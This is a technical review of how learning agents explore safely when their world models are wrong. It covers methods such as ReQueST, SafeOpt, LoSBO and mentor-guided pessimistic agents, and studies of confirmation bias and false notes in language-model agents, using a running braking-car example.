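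Reddy and colleagues tested this on a square map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the lower left corner, far from the trap. At deployment it started in the upper right, close to the trap, and had to go around it. Two comparison agents, one pursuing reward and the other moving at random, asked for judgments only about places they had reached in training. Neither learned to recognise any unsafe states, and they failed in 75% of deployments. ReQueST learned to recognise all the unsafe states without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap.

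Early in training, the reward model had been trained on neutral places in the lower left and good ones at the goal, further up and to the right. It predicted even higher rewards beyond the goal in the same direction. ReQueST's highest-reward queries therefore landed in the upper right corner, where the user marked them as neutral. The comparison agents' reward models still had this error at deployment.

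ReQueST also did better in a car-racing game, mainly because the comparison agents rarely left the road while learning and so couldn't tell good driving from bad. When Reddy and colleagues removed one kind of query at a time, they found that the queries with the lowest predicted reward mattered most in this game. But when they tested the map agents from the same starting point as in training, ReQueST did no better than the comparison agents, since queries about new situations are wasted if the agent will only encounter ones it has already seen.

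The users in all these experiments were programs that knew the right answers. A more serious objection is that a model generates the imagined behaviour, and that model can be wrong. Suppose the braking agent shows a person an imagined car that brakes from 20 m/s with an obstacle 30 metres ahead. The agent's model predicts that the car will stop after 20 metres, so the person sees a safe stop and marks it as good. That label is correct for the imagined scene, but it is no evidence that a real car would stop in time.

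The map experiment doesn't test this objection, because Reddy and colleagues hand-coded the correct rule of movement. They also let each query place the agent anywhere on the map, whether or not it could get there, and expected the method to fail without this freedom. In the car-racing game, the agent learned its generator from random driving, and the best results came from queries that were possible according to the generator. This is some evidence that an imperfect generator can be good enough, but none of the experiments varied how wrong it was. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that such models are hard to learn in complex visual environments.

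### Shorter imagined futures

A simpler precaution is to simulate shorter sequences of actions. In a long simulation, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so errors accumulate. In 2019, Michael Janner and colleagues introduced MBPO, which trains an agent on many short simulated sequences that start from states the agent has actually visited. Researchers have since questioned MBPO's assumption that a model is about equally accurate everywhere.

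*All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) shows why shorter sequences help by bounding how far an agent's real reward can fall below the reward its model predicts. The bound adds up, for every step, the worst model errors at that step and all earlier ones. Without discounting, it therefore grows roughly with the square of the sequence length, so halving the length cuts the bound to about a quarter.

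Planning over a short horizon can miss dangers that lie further ahead. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and its planner looks one second ahead, which covers 20 metres. An obstacle 35 metres away doesn't appear in any simulated future, so the planner doesn't brake for it. When the obstacle first appears, it is 20 metres away, but the car needs 40 metres to stop. This happens even if the model is perfect. As Wang and colleagues note, a short simulation that works well for learning a task doesn't show that a long-term safety condition holds.

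### Penalties for uncertainty

The agent could instead plan any distance ahead but avoid plans whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. Two 2020 methods, MOPO and MOReL, made this standard for agents that learn from a fixed dataset. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward where predictions are uncertain, with uncertainty typically measured by how much the predictions of an ensemble of models differ. MOReL ends the imagined sequence when uncertainty passes a threshold and treats the ending as a bad outcome.

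In the example with ten unfamiliar plans that are each actually worse by 1, the planner chooses one of them two times in three. If it first subtracts two standard deviations from every prediction, it chooses one of them only about one time in a hundred.

This works because the planner has a reliable estimate of how large its errors tend to be, which a misspecified model may not provide. The five straight-line models of braking disagreed by only about 0.4 metres at 20 m/s, so a planner that added twice that amount would predict a stopping distance of 20.8 metres instead of 20, but the car needs 40. COMBO, a successor to MOPO that some of the same researchers introduced in 2021, avoids explicit uncertainty estimates, which they had found unreliable enough in some settings to hurt performance.

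A penalty can also keep an agent that is still learning from discovering that an unfamiliar plan is good. Suppose there is only one unfamiliar plan, and it is really better than the 90 familiar ones by 1. The agent will choose it about 77% of the time without a penalty, but about 15% of the time with the penalty. In the other 85% of cases, the agent collects no data about the plan and will reject it again next time, like the agent that abandoned option B after one bad result.

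For an agent that will never receive new data, the only harm from penalizing uncertainty is a missed opportunity. If the agent learns as it acts, the penalty also determines what it learns. A planner without a penalty corrects the model errors it exploits, but on a road it may have to collide with something to do so. Older exploration methods such as R-Max, like LOVE, actively favor unknown places. Neither a penalty nor a bonus for uncertainty makes an action both safe and informative.

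### Stopping where the model is unsure

Frauenknecht and colleagues propose a compromise called Infoprop, based mostly on their own earlier work. The length of an imagined sequence varies: it stops when the networks in an ensemble disagree too much about a single step, or when smaller uncertainties add up to too much over several steps. The agent can therefore plan far ahead in familiar situations but only a few steps ahead in less familiar ones.

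Infoprop also separates the networks' disagreement from the randomness they predict in the environment. Ordinary simulations mix the two, so over many steps the simulated outcomes become much more random than the real ones. In a test on a simple random walk, the spread of Infoprop's simulated outcomes stayed close to the true spread.

The Mini Wheelbot, a small one-wheeled robot that falls over unless its motors constantly correct its balance, learned to race with this method. After 11 minutes of real driving, it clearly outperformed a conventional controller that plans with a nonlinear model.

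Dyna-SAuR, a related method for safe exploration, trains a second policy to replace actions that would eventually lead to a failure or to a region where the model's predictions are uncertain. It reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only keep the expected number of failures below a limit. As the agent collects data, the region where predictions are certain grows, and the second policy permits more actions. The agent can therefore expand its knowledge gradually, which eases the conflict between safety and learning. However, it learns nothing about places it can reach only through uncertain regions, and Frauenknecht and colleagues say the method gives no rigorous guarantee.

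All of this assumes that uncertainty indicates error, which Frauenknecht and colleagues say requires a model with sufficient capacity. They also assume that the model is right on average where its uncertainty is low. The straight-line braking models violate both conditions, and Infoprop would not interrupt their simulation of a stop from 20 m/s.

*Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) reports a related failure in a large neural network with more capacity, the recurrent model used by Dreamer, which predicts future states in a compressed form learned from images. Disagreement among an ensemble of networks reflected uncertainty about individual steps, but did not reliably reflect the error that built up over long imagined sequences. These sequences tended to drift back towards regions that the training data covered well, where the networks agreed again even as the imagined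 future moved further from the real one. For example, such a model might imagine that a skidding car returns to the middle of the road, where its predictions look normal and have low uncertainty, so a rule that stops sequences at high uncertainty would let this one continue.

### Repairing the model from comparisons

Penalties and stopping rules don't correct the model's errors. Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to correct them without having the agent act in the environment. They observe that people who couldn't demonstrate how to drive a robot can still see that it shouldn't pass through a wall. In their method, RENEW, a person compares two movements predicted by the model and chooses the more realistic one.

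When people compare paths predicted by a world model, their answers depend on how the question is worded. In a maze, a path that cuts through a wall reaches the goal sooner, so people asked which path is better at the task may prefer it and reinforce the model's error. They will reject it if asked which path is more realistic.

RENEW then adjusts the world model so that it gives realistic movements a higher probability. If ℓ(σ) is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a movement σ, the method assumes that a person prefers σ₀ to σ₁ with probability

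1 / (1 + exp(ℓ(σ₁) − ℓ(σ₀))),

and changes the model to make the answers it received as likely as possible. It asks most of its questions about situations where an ensemble disagrees, and it updates the ensemble between rounds of questions.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the method on mazes of four sizes, using models that had each learned from 500 observed movements. The table shows the percentage of movements the models predicted correctly before and after training on 1,600 answers.

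| Maze | Before | Questions at random | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| 10 × 10 | 87.6% | 93.2% | 97.2% |
| 15 × 15 | 87.8% | 92.3% | 94.4% |
| 20 × 20 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

Random and directed questions both helped, and directed ones helped more, though in the two larger mazes the difference was within the margin of error. In the puzzle game Sokoban, training on 100,000 answers to random questions made the model slightly worse, apparently because it overwrote what the model had already learned. With RENEW, the model's error fell by about a third.

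However, when the models started from nothing and the questions were random, they needed about a million comparisons to learn as much as they could from 1,000 observed movements. The method therefore makes sense mainly for correcting an existing model when new observations are dangerous or impossible.

The answers came from a program with access to the true result of every movement, so nobody yet knows how well the method works with people, who make mistakes and can judge only obvious violations of physics. A person could reject a prediction that a car drives through a wall, but might not notice a prediction that it stops in 20 metres instead of 40. Few questions are about errors that all the networks share, so the choice of questions has the same weakness as the penalties.

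Bhamidipaty and colleagues also measured how well the models predicted movements, but not how a planner used those predictions. After the repair, the model of the 10 × 10 maze was still wrong about one movement in 36. Even one wall that the model wrongly treats as open can lead a planner searching for the shortest route to choose a blocked path.

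## When safety limits come from the same wrong model

A designer can limit the harm from a bad plan by restricting the agent to actions known to be safe. But if that set never grows, the agent never learns about other actions. Researchers have therefore built agents that start with a few safe actions and add more as they learn. These agents compute their own limits from a learned model, so an error in the model can make both the plan and the limits wrong.

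### How SafeOpt enlarges its safe set

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. It looks for the best setting of something, such as a robot's controller or a medical treatment, by testing one setting at a time. Each test returns a noisy measurement of an unknown function f, and a setting x is safe if f(x) is at least a threshold h. For a treatment, f might be the patient's comfort. The agent starts with at least one setting it knows to be safe, then repeats five steps. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes these steps in detail.

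1. It fits a Gaussian process to its results. This is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of settings have a joint normal distribution. The designer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two settings are correlated. For each setting x, the fitted process gives a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which is small near past tests.
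2. It computes a lower bound μ(x) − cσ(x) and an upper bound μ(x) + cσ(x), where c is a scaling factor.
3. It certifies settings as safe. In the original version, the agent knows L, the steepest slope that f can have. It takes the lower bound at a certified setting and adds every other setting that f could reach from there without falling below h. A variant popular in robotics does without L and certifies any setting whose own lower bound is at least h.
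4. It chooses the next test from the certified settings that might be the best, or that might allow it to certify more if the result is good. Among these, it takes the one with the widest gap between its bounds. Tests that could enlarge the set are usually near its edge.
5. It adds the result to its data and starts again.

As with the straight-line braking model, σ depends on where the agent has tested but not on what it found. If the designer keeps the kernel fixed, a surprising result changes the agent's estimate without making the agent less certain.

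The braking agent's model is a Gaussian process with a kernel that allows only straight lines through zero. After 25 tests at 10 m/s, the agent estimated a slope of 1.0 ± 0.02. Suppose the car must stop before an obstacle 30 metres away, and the agent uses the variant without L and a scaling factor of 3. Its upper bound on the stopping distance at speed v is then 1.06v, so it certifies every speed up to 28.3 m/s. Its bounds are furthest apart at the highest speeds, so it next tests about 28 m/s. The car needs 78 metres to stop from that speed, so it hits the obstacle at 22 m/s.

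The highest speed that is really safe is 17.3 m/s. The scaling factor would have to be about 37 to exclude everything above it.

### The assumption that carries the guarantee

SafeOpt comes with a proof that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it never tests an unsafe setting. The proof requires f to stay between the two bounds at every setting, throughout the search. A common formula for a scaling factor that achieves this is

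c = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))),

where R limits the size of the noise and γ is the most information that the tests so far could have provided, according to the model. B is an upper bound on the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel can build. In plain words, the RKHS norm measures how irregular a function is by the kernel's standards. A function that varies a lot over short distances has a large norm.

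For the braking agent's kernel, the norm of a line is its slope. The true curve, 0.1v², has no norm under this kernel because it isn't a straight line, so no value of B would make the guarantee hold. Designers can reduce this problem by choosing a kernel flexible enough to approximate any continuous function. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) consider the assumption that f has a finite norm harmless in most cases, but they regard the need to know an upper bound on that norm as a severe limitation.

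To see how much depends on B, suppose there is no noise. The scaling factor is then B, as Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*. An agent starts with an estimate of 0 everywhere, a standard deviation of 1 and a safety threshold of 0. The kernel correlation between two settings a distance r apart is exp(−r²/2). The agent tests one setting and measures a value of 2. If B is 2, it can certify settings up to 0.83 away as safe. This distance falls to 0.20 if B is 10 and 0.05 if B is 40. SafeOpt searches over a grid, so if the grid points are 0.1 apart, the agent with B = 40 certifies nothing new and repeats its first test forever.

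Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that would turn ordinary engineering knowledge into an upper bound. Some methods estimate the norm from a function's values at a finite number of settings, but in general they give a lower bound, and safety requires an upper one. The designer can't find B by trial and error either, because the safety limits have to hold from the first test.

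### Too small a bound and too large a bound

Most engineers who have used SafeOpt have set c to 2, 3 or 4 instead of using the formula. Fiedler and colleagues tested how this affects the bounds. They generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10, drew 10,000 sets of measurements from each, and set c to 2. On average, the true function left the bounds somewhere for 27% of the sets of measurements, though the rate varied enormously between functions. The measurements covered only a quarter of the range over which the researchers checked the bounds, so many of the failures may have been in places without data. But an agent relies on the bounds in such places when it enlarges its safe set.

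They then ran SafeOpt itself, again on 100 functions with a norm of 10. They did 10,000 runs per function, with 20 tests in each run. In the versions that used a bound B, the accepted probability of failure was 1%. The last row of the table shows their own method, LoSBO. Performance is the value of the best setting the agent identified, on a scale from the safety threshold (0%) to the function's maximum (100%).

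| Method | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, c = 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 2.5 (too small) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, B = 10 (correct) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, B = 20 (too large) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0.02% | 0% | 0% | 90.9% |

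The guarantee is supposed to hold for each function separately, so the average of 0.86% with B = 2.5 doesn't show that the 1% target was met. On the worst function, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs included an unsafe test. An engineer usually has just one function and can't tell in advance whether it is one of the bad ones.

A bound that is too large keeps the agent safe mainly by preventing it from leaving its starting point. Even the correct bound stopped almost a third of the runs from getting started, and doubling it stopped two thirds. A designer who raises B because they are unsure of it will therefore often end up with an agent that learns nothing.

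In another experiment, SafeOpt had the correct norm but used a kernel that assumed f varied over distances four times as long as it really did. SafeOpt still made unsafe tests often enough that Fiedler and colleagues call the result unacceptable for real use.

They acknowledge that SafeOpt with a constant scaling factor has worked well on real machines. If a robot can survive a few crashes, a designer can adjust the factor until the crashes stop, though other methods suit that situation better. Their criticism concerns the tasks SafeOpt was designed for, where even one failure is too many.

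### Limits that don't use the learned model

LoSBO keeps the Gaussian process for choosing tests but doesn't use it to decide which tests are safe. It needs two numbers in advance: L, the steepest possible slope, and E, the largest possible measurement error. If the agent has measured y at one setting, it certifies every setting at a distance d for which

y − E − Ld ≥ h.

If L and E are correct, the true value at the first setting is at least y − E, and f can fall by at most Ld between the first setting and the second. LoSBO therefore never makes an unsafe test, whatever its Gaussian process predicts. The designer can adjust the scaling factor during the search because it no longer affects safety.

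Suppose the braking agent's measurements are off by at most 1 metre, and an engineer knows that between 0 and 20 m/s, each extra metre per second adds at most 4 metres to the stopping distance. A test at 10 m/s leaves 20 metres to spare before the obstacle, so the agent certifies speeds up to 14.75 m/s. If its measurements happen to be exact, a test at that speed lets it certify speeds up to 16.6 m/s, and further tests bring it close to 17.0 but never past the true limit of 17.3.

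Now suppose the agent takes L from its own straight-line model, in which each extra metre per second adds only 1 metre. After the same first test, it certifies 29 m/s. The method protects the agent only if L does not come from the faulty model. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or a high-fidelity simulation, but a simulation is also a model and may contain the same mistake.

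The experiments don't show what happens when L is wrong, because Fiedler and colleagues computed it from the true functions and added 10% to be safe. They also have no proof that LoSBO will find the best setting it could safely reach. They suspect that it sometimes fails to explore properly, though they never saw this happen.

### Estimating irregularity from data

In *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) object that engineers don't know L or E either, and that estimating L is about as hard as estimating the RKHS norm, so they estimate the norm instead. After each test, their agent generates 1,000 random functions that the kernel allows and that fit the measurements so far. It computes their norms and sets B near the top of the range, but never below a neural network's estimate of the norm. As measurements accumulate, the random functions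 become more like the true one, and B gets closer to the true norm.

The guarantee assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. Tokmak and colleagues admit that nobody has access to the distribution that real functions come from, so the assumption amounts to a prior. The designer no longer has to guess B but has to trust how the agent generates its random functions.

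They tested the estimate on 200 artificial functions with norms between 1 and 10. It was too low for only two, although the settings they chose allowed for a failure rate of about 10%. But these functions were also random combinations of the same kernel, so the test provides little evidence about other kinds of functions.

On a function with a norm of 5, SafeOpt made unsafe tests with B = 1 and failed to find the maximum in the available time with B = 25. The new method found the maximum without making any unsafe tests. It also made none on six simulated control tasks, where SafeOpt with a small B often made unsafe tests, for instance by crashing a lunar lander. The new method also improved the balance of a real pendulum over 30 tests, all of them safe.

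The method computes separate norms for small regions around past tests, which lets the agent move faster where f is smooth. Tokmak and colleagues justify this with an example in which each step multiplies a system's deviation from balance by a number a. If a is 0.9999, a deviation of 1 shrinks to about 0.00005 after 100,000 steps. If a is 1.0001, it grows to about 22,000. They conclude that f is probably most irregular in unsafe regions, which the agent will never enter, so the method doesn't need to estimate the norm there.

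In the same example, measurements at values of *a* well below 1 would show a smooth function and give little sign of the cliff just beyond the safe region. An agent that estimates the function's irregularity from these measurements has to assume that the function doesn't become more irregular at the edge of that region. This assumption could be dangerous because the agent would test there next.

### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

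Zhang and colleagues' method, SAFE-BOCP, makes no assumptions about the shape of the function that determines safety. In return, the designer has to accept that some tests will be unsafe and choose the largest acceptable share, α. The method uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's bounds according to how often they have recently failed.

The agent keeps a running score that rises after each unsafe test and falls slightly after each safe one. A higher score means a larger scaling factor and a smaller safe set. If the score reaches 1, the scaling factor becomes infinite, and the agent goes back to the settings it knew to be safe at the start until the score has fallen again. The score therefore can't rise much above 1, which limits how many unsafe tests the agent can make.

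This works for any function and any kernel, provided that the starting settings are safe and the agent can recognise an unsafe result. If measurements are noisy, the designer also needs to know how likely large errors are. The agent then treats a result as unsafe unless it clears the threshold by a margin, and the limit on violations holds with a chosen probability instead of with certainty.

In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues used a wrong kernel and set α to 30%. Over 50 tests, their method, SAFE-BOCP, kept the share of unsafe tests below 30% and reached 97.5% of the best possible value. SafeOpt, which was supposed to make no unsafe tests, exceeded 30% for a substantial part of the run and reached 94.5%. They also had both methods recommend films to ten people, counting a film as unsafe if the person rated it below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt recommended unsafe films, while SAFE-BOCP kept their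 share to the chosen level.

SAFE-BOCP corrects its model by letting it fail, which is acceptable for films. If the braking agent ran 50 tests with α = 10%, it could hit the obstacle five times without breaking the guarantee, but the first collision might destroy the car.

### Curiosity and irreversible harm

Under the hot stove effect, overestimates correct themselves, but the correction comes too late when the harm is irreversible. Much of reinforcement learning theory excludes this case by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other state, and so can recover from any mistake.

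Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove what can happen without that assumption. Their agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, which means that in any computable environment, its expected future reward approaches the best still possible from its current position. If the true environment is computable and contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum, then for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or it becomes inaccessible to the agent. An event becomes inaccessible when the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability.

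The reason is that such an agent must keep trying every course of action, unless it already receives nearly the maximum reward and has nothing better to look for. If it gave up a course of action for good, some computable environment would match everything it had seen so far but give the maximum reward for that course of action from then on. The agent would never become optimal in that environment, yet it must become optimal in every computable environment.

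If the event is the agent's own destruction and each dangerous attempt carries a 1% risk, the agent has a 50% chance of surviving 69 attempts and a 1% chance of surviving 459. If it keeps trying, it will eventually be destroyed unless it loses the ability to destroy itself. A chess program would lose nothing useful this way, but an agent in the physical world would also have to lose most of its other abilities, so Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated.

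An agent in a trap it can't escape still counts as optimal, because nothing it could do would earn more. The definition of success therefore doesn't distinguish an agent that learned everything safely from one that ruined its prospects while learning.

This agent's problem is the opposite of the braking agent's. It considers every computable environment, so the true one is among them, but it also can't rule out that going over a cliff leads to paradise. The theorem does not cover an agent that knows from the start that certain actions are fatal, or one that aims for something weaker than optimality in every environment. It also describes what happens eventually, and an agent may do useful work for a long time before then.

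Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person who already acts safely. The more information Mentee expects to gain from exploring, the more likely it is to hand control to the mentor. Over time, its performance comes to match or exceed the mentor's, and the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. In a simple simulated environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, it outperformed both the mentor and existing agents with optimality guarantees.

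Mentee uses its expected information gain to decide when to ask for help. The braking tests showed that this gain can be low when the model is badly wrong. Mentee avoids this problem in theory because it considers all computable environments. A practical version would have to use a smaller model class and might then stop asking while it still needed help.

### A pessimist that asks first

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) combine a mentor with deliberate pessimism. Their agent takes its most probable world models, in order, until their probabilities add up to a chosen threshold, such as 95%. It then looks for the policy that gets the most reward in the worst of these models.

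Before acting, the agent also draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and computes how much reward the mentor would earn in that world. It lets the mentor choose the action if this amount exceeds the pessimistic value of its own policy by more than a random margin, or if that pessimistic value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent gives some probability to both the true environment and the mentor's real policy. They also assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent never actually receives a reward below some positive amount. Under these conditions, the agent eventually performs at least as well as its mentor, and the probability that it asks for help approaches zero.

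Their safety result concerns events that have never happened before. If the designer chooses a suitable class of models and makes the agent pessimistic enough, then with probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent is never the first to cause such an event, so either the mentor causes it first or it never happens. The designer doesn't have to define the event, or even think of it, as long as it is simple enough to fall within a class chosen in advance.

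Roughly, this works because for any event that hasn't happened yet, the agent can consider a model that agrees with the true one until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The evidence so far fits both models equally well. As long as this model remains in the pessimistic agent's set, a plan that leads straight to the event looks worthless.

Earlier work on robust agents often assumed that the agent knows roughly how every state leads to every other. Cohen and Hutter point out that an agent can learn this only by visiting the failures it is supposed to avoid. They also prefer a mentor who chooses actions to one who watches and intervenes, because a careful person might never stumble into a complicated disaster but might also fail to recognise one in the agent's plans.

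The main practical difficulty is that nobody can compute this agent's beliefs in general. Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations will keep the agent's good properties. Choosing how pessimistic to make the agent is also difficult. They cite experiments from 2003 in which always planning for the worst possible outcome hurt an agent's performance more than it helped, but too little pessimism brings back the danger.

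### Bounding the probability of harm

An agent could also use its beliefs to limit the risk of each action directly. Suppose its models include the true one, with prior probability w. Unlucky evidence can lower the true model's posterior probability, but a result Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that the probability of it ever falling below δw is at most δ.

Before each action, the agent can find the highest probability of harm predicted by any model with a posterior of at least δw. With probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is never lower than the true probability of harm. The agent can then refuse any action whose estimate is too high.

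Suppose the braking agent considers two models. The straight line, d = v, has a prior of 0.999999, and the correct curve, d = 0.1v², has a prior of one in a million. Both predict 10 metres at 10 m/s, so no number of tests at that speed changes their probabilities. A pessimistic agent that considers only enough models to cover 95% of its belief uses the straight line alone, approaches the obstacle at 20 m/s, and crashes. With δ = 0.01, the cutoff for the bound on harm is one in a hundred million. The curve's probability is above that cutoff, so an agent using the bound still considers the curve, which predicts a collision, and refuses to approach at 20 m/s.

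This protection limits what the agent can do, and the designer can't know w without knowing which model is true. With N equally likely models, w is 1/N, but a larger class lowers the cutoff and adds more far-fetched models that the agent must take into account. If the agent considers enough models, at least one will predict disaster from almost any action. The cautious agent may then refuse to do anything useful, just as the curious agent explores without end because some model predicts an extremely good outcome.

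If the agent's set of models doesn't include the true one, the bound gives no protection. Suppose the braking agent considers only straight lines through zero. After its 25 tests at 10 m/s, a line would predict a collision at 20 m/s only if its slope were at least 25 standard deviations above the estimate. Every line with appreciable probability predicts a safe stop, so even the worst case looks safe. The agent won't ask its mentor either, because in all of these models the mentor's slower approach earns less reward than the agent's own.

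## False beliefs in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, a neural network trained on text, chooses actions such as running a command, searching for a document or moving a simulated body. It usually has no separate world model of the kind a planning robot uses. Some of its beliefs about its environment are in the network's weights, which usually stay fixed while the agent works. Others are in its context, the text it is currently processing, which includes its instructions and the results of its latest actions. Many agents also save notes to files and read them later.

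An agent's weights affect which explanations it thinks of first, and it designs its tests around those. Its context limits which evidence it can use. An agent that sees only its ten latest results has no evidence about an option it last tried eleven rounds ago. Notes can preserve a conclusion after the evidence for it is gone. If an agent writes that a command doesn't work, it may keep avoiding the command long after the failed attempts have dropped out of its context.

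### Tests that can only confirm

In 1960, the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to find the rule by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" may try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and get a yes both times. Trying 1, 2, 3 would expose the mistake, but tests like these never can, because every triple that fits the narrow rule also fits the true one.

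*FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) tests 12 language models on a word-based version of this task, since the original was probably in their training data. In one game, the model is given the names of three vertebrates, but the hidden rule is "animals". On each turn, it states its current hypothesis and proposes three more items, and a second copy of the same model judges whether they fit the rule. If the hypothesis is "vertebrates", proposing a dog, a frog and a trout gives no information about whether the rule is broader. Proposing an ant, a snail and a worm would be more informative. Each model played 100 games of up to 20 turns.

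The best model, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75% of the games, and only 27% of its tests were ones it expected to confirm its hypothesis. For models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, that share was 66% to 82%, and none solved more than 41% of the games. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, solved only 12% and 21%, fewer than any of the models that answered directly.

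Bertolazzi and colleagues also compared all 1,200 games, allowing for differences in ability between the models. They estimate that the odds of success are about an eighth as high when three quarters of the tests are confirming as when a quarter are. Mistakes by the judging model made little difference. The comparison doesn't prove that confirming tests cause failure, because a model that can't think of a broader hypothesis will probably run many confirming tests and also fail.

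Confirming tests aren't always a mistake, because they can expose a hypothesis that is too broad, as Klayman and Ha pointed out in 1987. For example, if a player suspects the rule is "animals" but it is "mammals", proposing a trout, an ant and a snail will get the answer "no". Bertolazzi and colleagues designed their games so that the first guess would usually be too narrow, and when they analyzed individual turns, they found that this was the most common case.

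In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) kept Wason's number triples but used a variety of rules, such as "all odd". They tested eight models, three of them both with and without reasoning, in 80 games of up to 45 rounds each. Success rates ranged from 6% for the smallest model without reasoning to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often tested triples that didn't fit their own guess tended to succeed more often, but results from the three models tested both ways show that this doesn't fully explain the differences in success.

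| Model | Success without reasoning | Success with reasoning | Contradicting tests without reasoning | Contradicting tests with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 26% | 13% |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 33% | 12% |

With reasoning, all three models solved more games, even though a smaller share of their tests could have shown that a guess was too narrow. They may have made better guesses from the same evidence, or searched long enough to find harder rules.

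Jhaveri and colleagues then tried two instructions that psychologists had developed for people. The first tells the model to pick a property of its last triple and propose a triple with the opposite property. The second tells it to find two rules at once, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. They report that such instructions raised average success from 42% to 56%, but these figures match only the six cases in which models reasoned before answering. In the other five, the first instruction raised average success from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%. Advice to look for counterexamples may therefore help only models that can work out how to follow it.

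They also trained models on examples of this behaviour. The trained models did better on a different discovery task without special instructions, and they got better at correcting their own wrong answers to maths problems.

### What thirteen agents wrote down

A rule-discovery game is short enough for the model to keep every result in its context, but an agent that works for days has to rely more on its notes. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) studied such notes by placing 13 agents on a simulated island for 30 hours each. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.7 and could move, jump, and pick up, place or throw objects. The researchers set no task but encouraged the agents to be curious.

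Each hour, the researchers cleared the agent's context and reset the island, but kept the agent's files. One file recorded events, and another recorded knowledge and techniques. The agent began each hour with the whole knowledge file in its context but only one-line summaries of past events, so it had to look up the details of the events behind its conclusions.

Cloos and colleagues then gave these agents an hour for each of four tasks and compared them with 13 agents whose files contained only instructions. Both groups had the same weights, so any learning had to come from the notes.

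| Task | Agents with 30 hours of notes | Agents without notes |
|---|---|---|
| Build five-block towers | 8 of 13 built more than two | 2 of 13 built more than two |
| Put objects on the island's highest point, the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire from the ground | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar overall, but two reached only 4 blocks | Every agent built higher than 4 blocks |

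Experience mostly helped, but on the last task two experienced agents did worse than every agent without notes. We can't tell whether these two had become worse over time, because nobody gave them the task when they first arrived.

Agent 7 was among the weakest tower builders. According to its notes, the Place command couldn't stack blocks reliably, so it should throw them into position instead. Cloos and colleagues deleted every mention of this false belief and ran both versions of the agent on the task five times. The edited version built significantly taller towers. Because they also reran the original version, one unlucky attempt can't explain the difference.

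The removal test used only this agent, which the researchers selected. All five runs tested the same set of notes, so they show that a false note can impair an agent, but not how often agents write such notes.

A note like this could survive because an agent that thinks placing is unreliable will throw its blocks instead, so it collects little evidence about placing, much like the agent that abandoned option B after one bad result. Even a successful placement wouldn't contradict the note, because one success doesn't show that placing works reliably. The original mistake could be minor. For example, the Place command fails if the target is more than 7 metres away, and an agent that kept standing too far from its tower might conclude that stacking was the problem.

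Cloos and colleagues sensibly told the agents to distinguish what they had verified from what they suspected, and to rewrite a belief as soon as they disproved it. But an agent can follow the second instruction only if it does something that could disprove the belief. The agents were also told not to include dates or references to earlier sessions in the knowledge file, which makes it harder to see when an agent last checked a claim.

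### Missing knowledge and corrected notes

An agent's notes can also limit its exploration by omitting something. Agent 12 was the only one that never recorded how to combine jumping with moving, and it never got onto a raised platform, either during its 30 hours or in the later tasks. In 25 consecutive sessions, it arranged blocks into a picture on the ground. It began each session by reading its list of past pictures and choosing a new one, and the list gave it no reason to try climbing.

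Even a true note can lead an agent away from a better method. Agent 1 had discovered that a block goes higher when thrown during a jump. Without its notes on this technique, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the Spire, compared with one minute when it had them. But in the task that rewarded quantity, it got more objects onto the Spire without the notes, apparently because it went back to placing objects instead of throwing them, which was slower but more reliable.

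Other agents corrected their mistakes. Agent 9 had recorded as a fact that it couldn't place the island's rock. It tried again from a greater height and succeeded, then used the rock as a step to reach the Spire.

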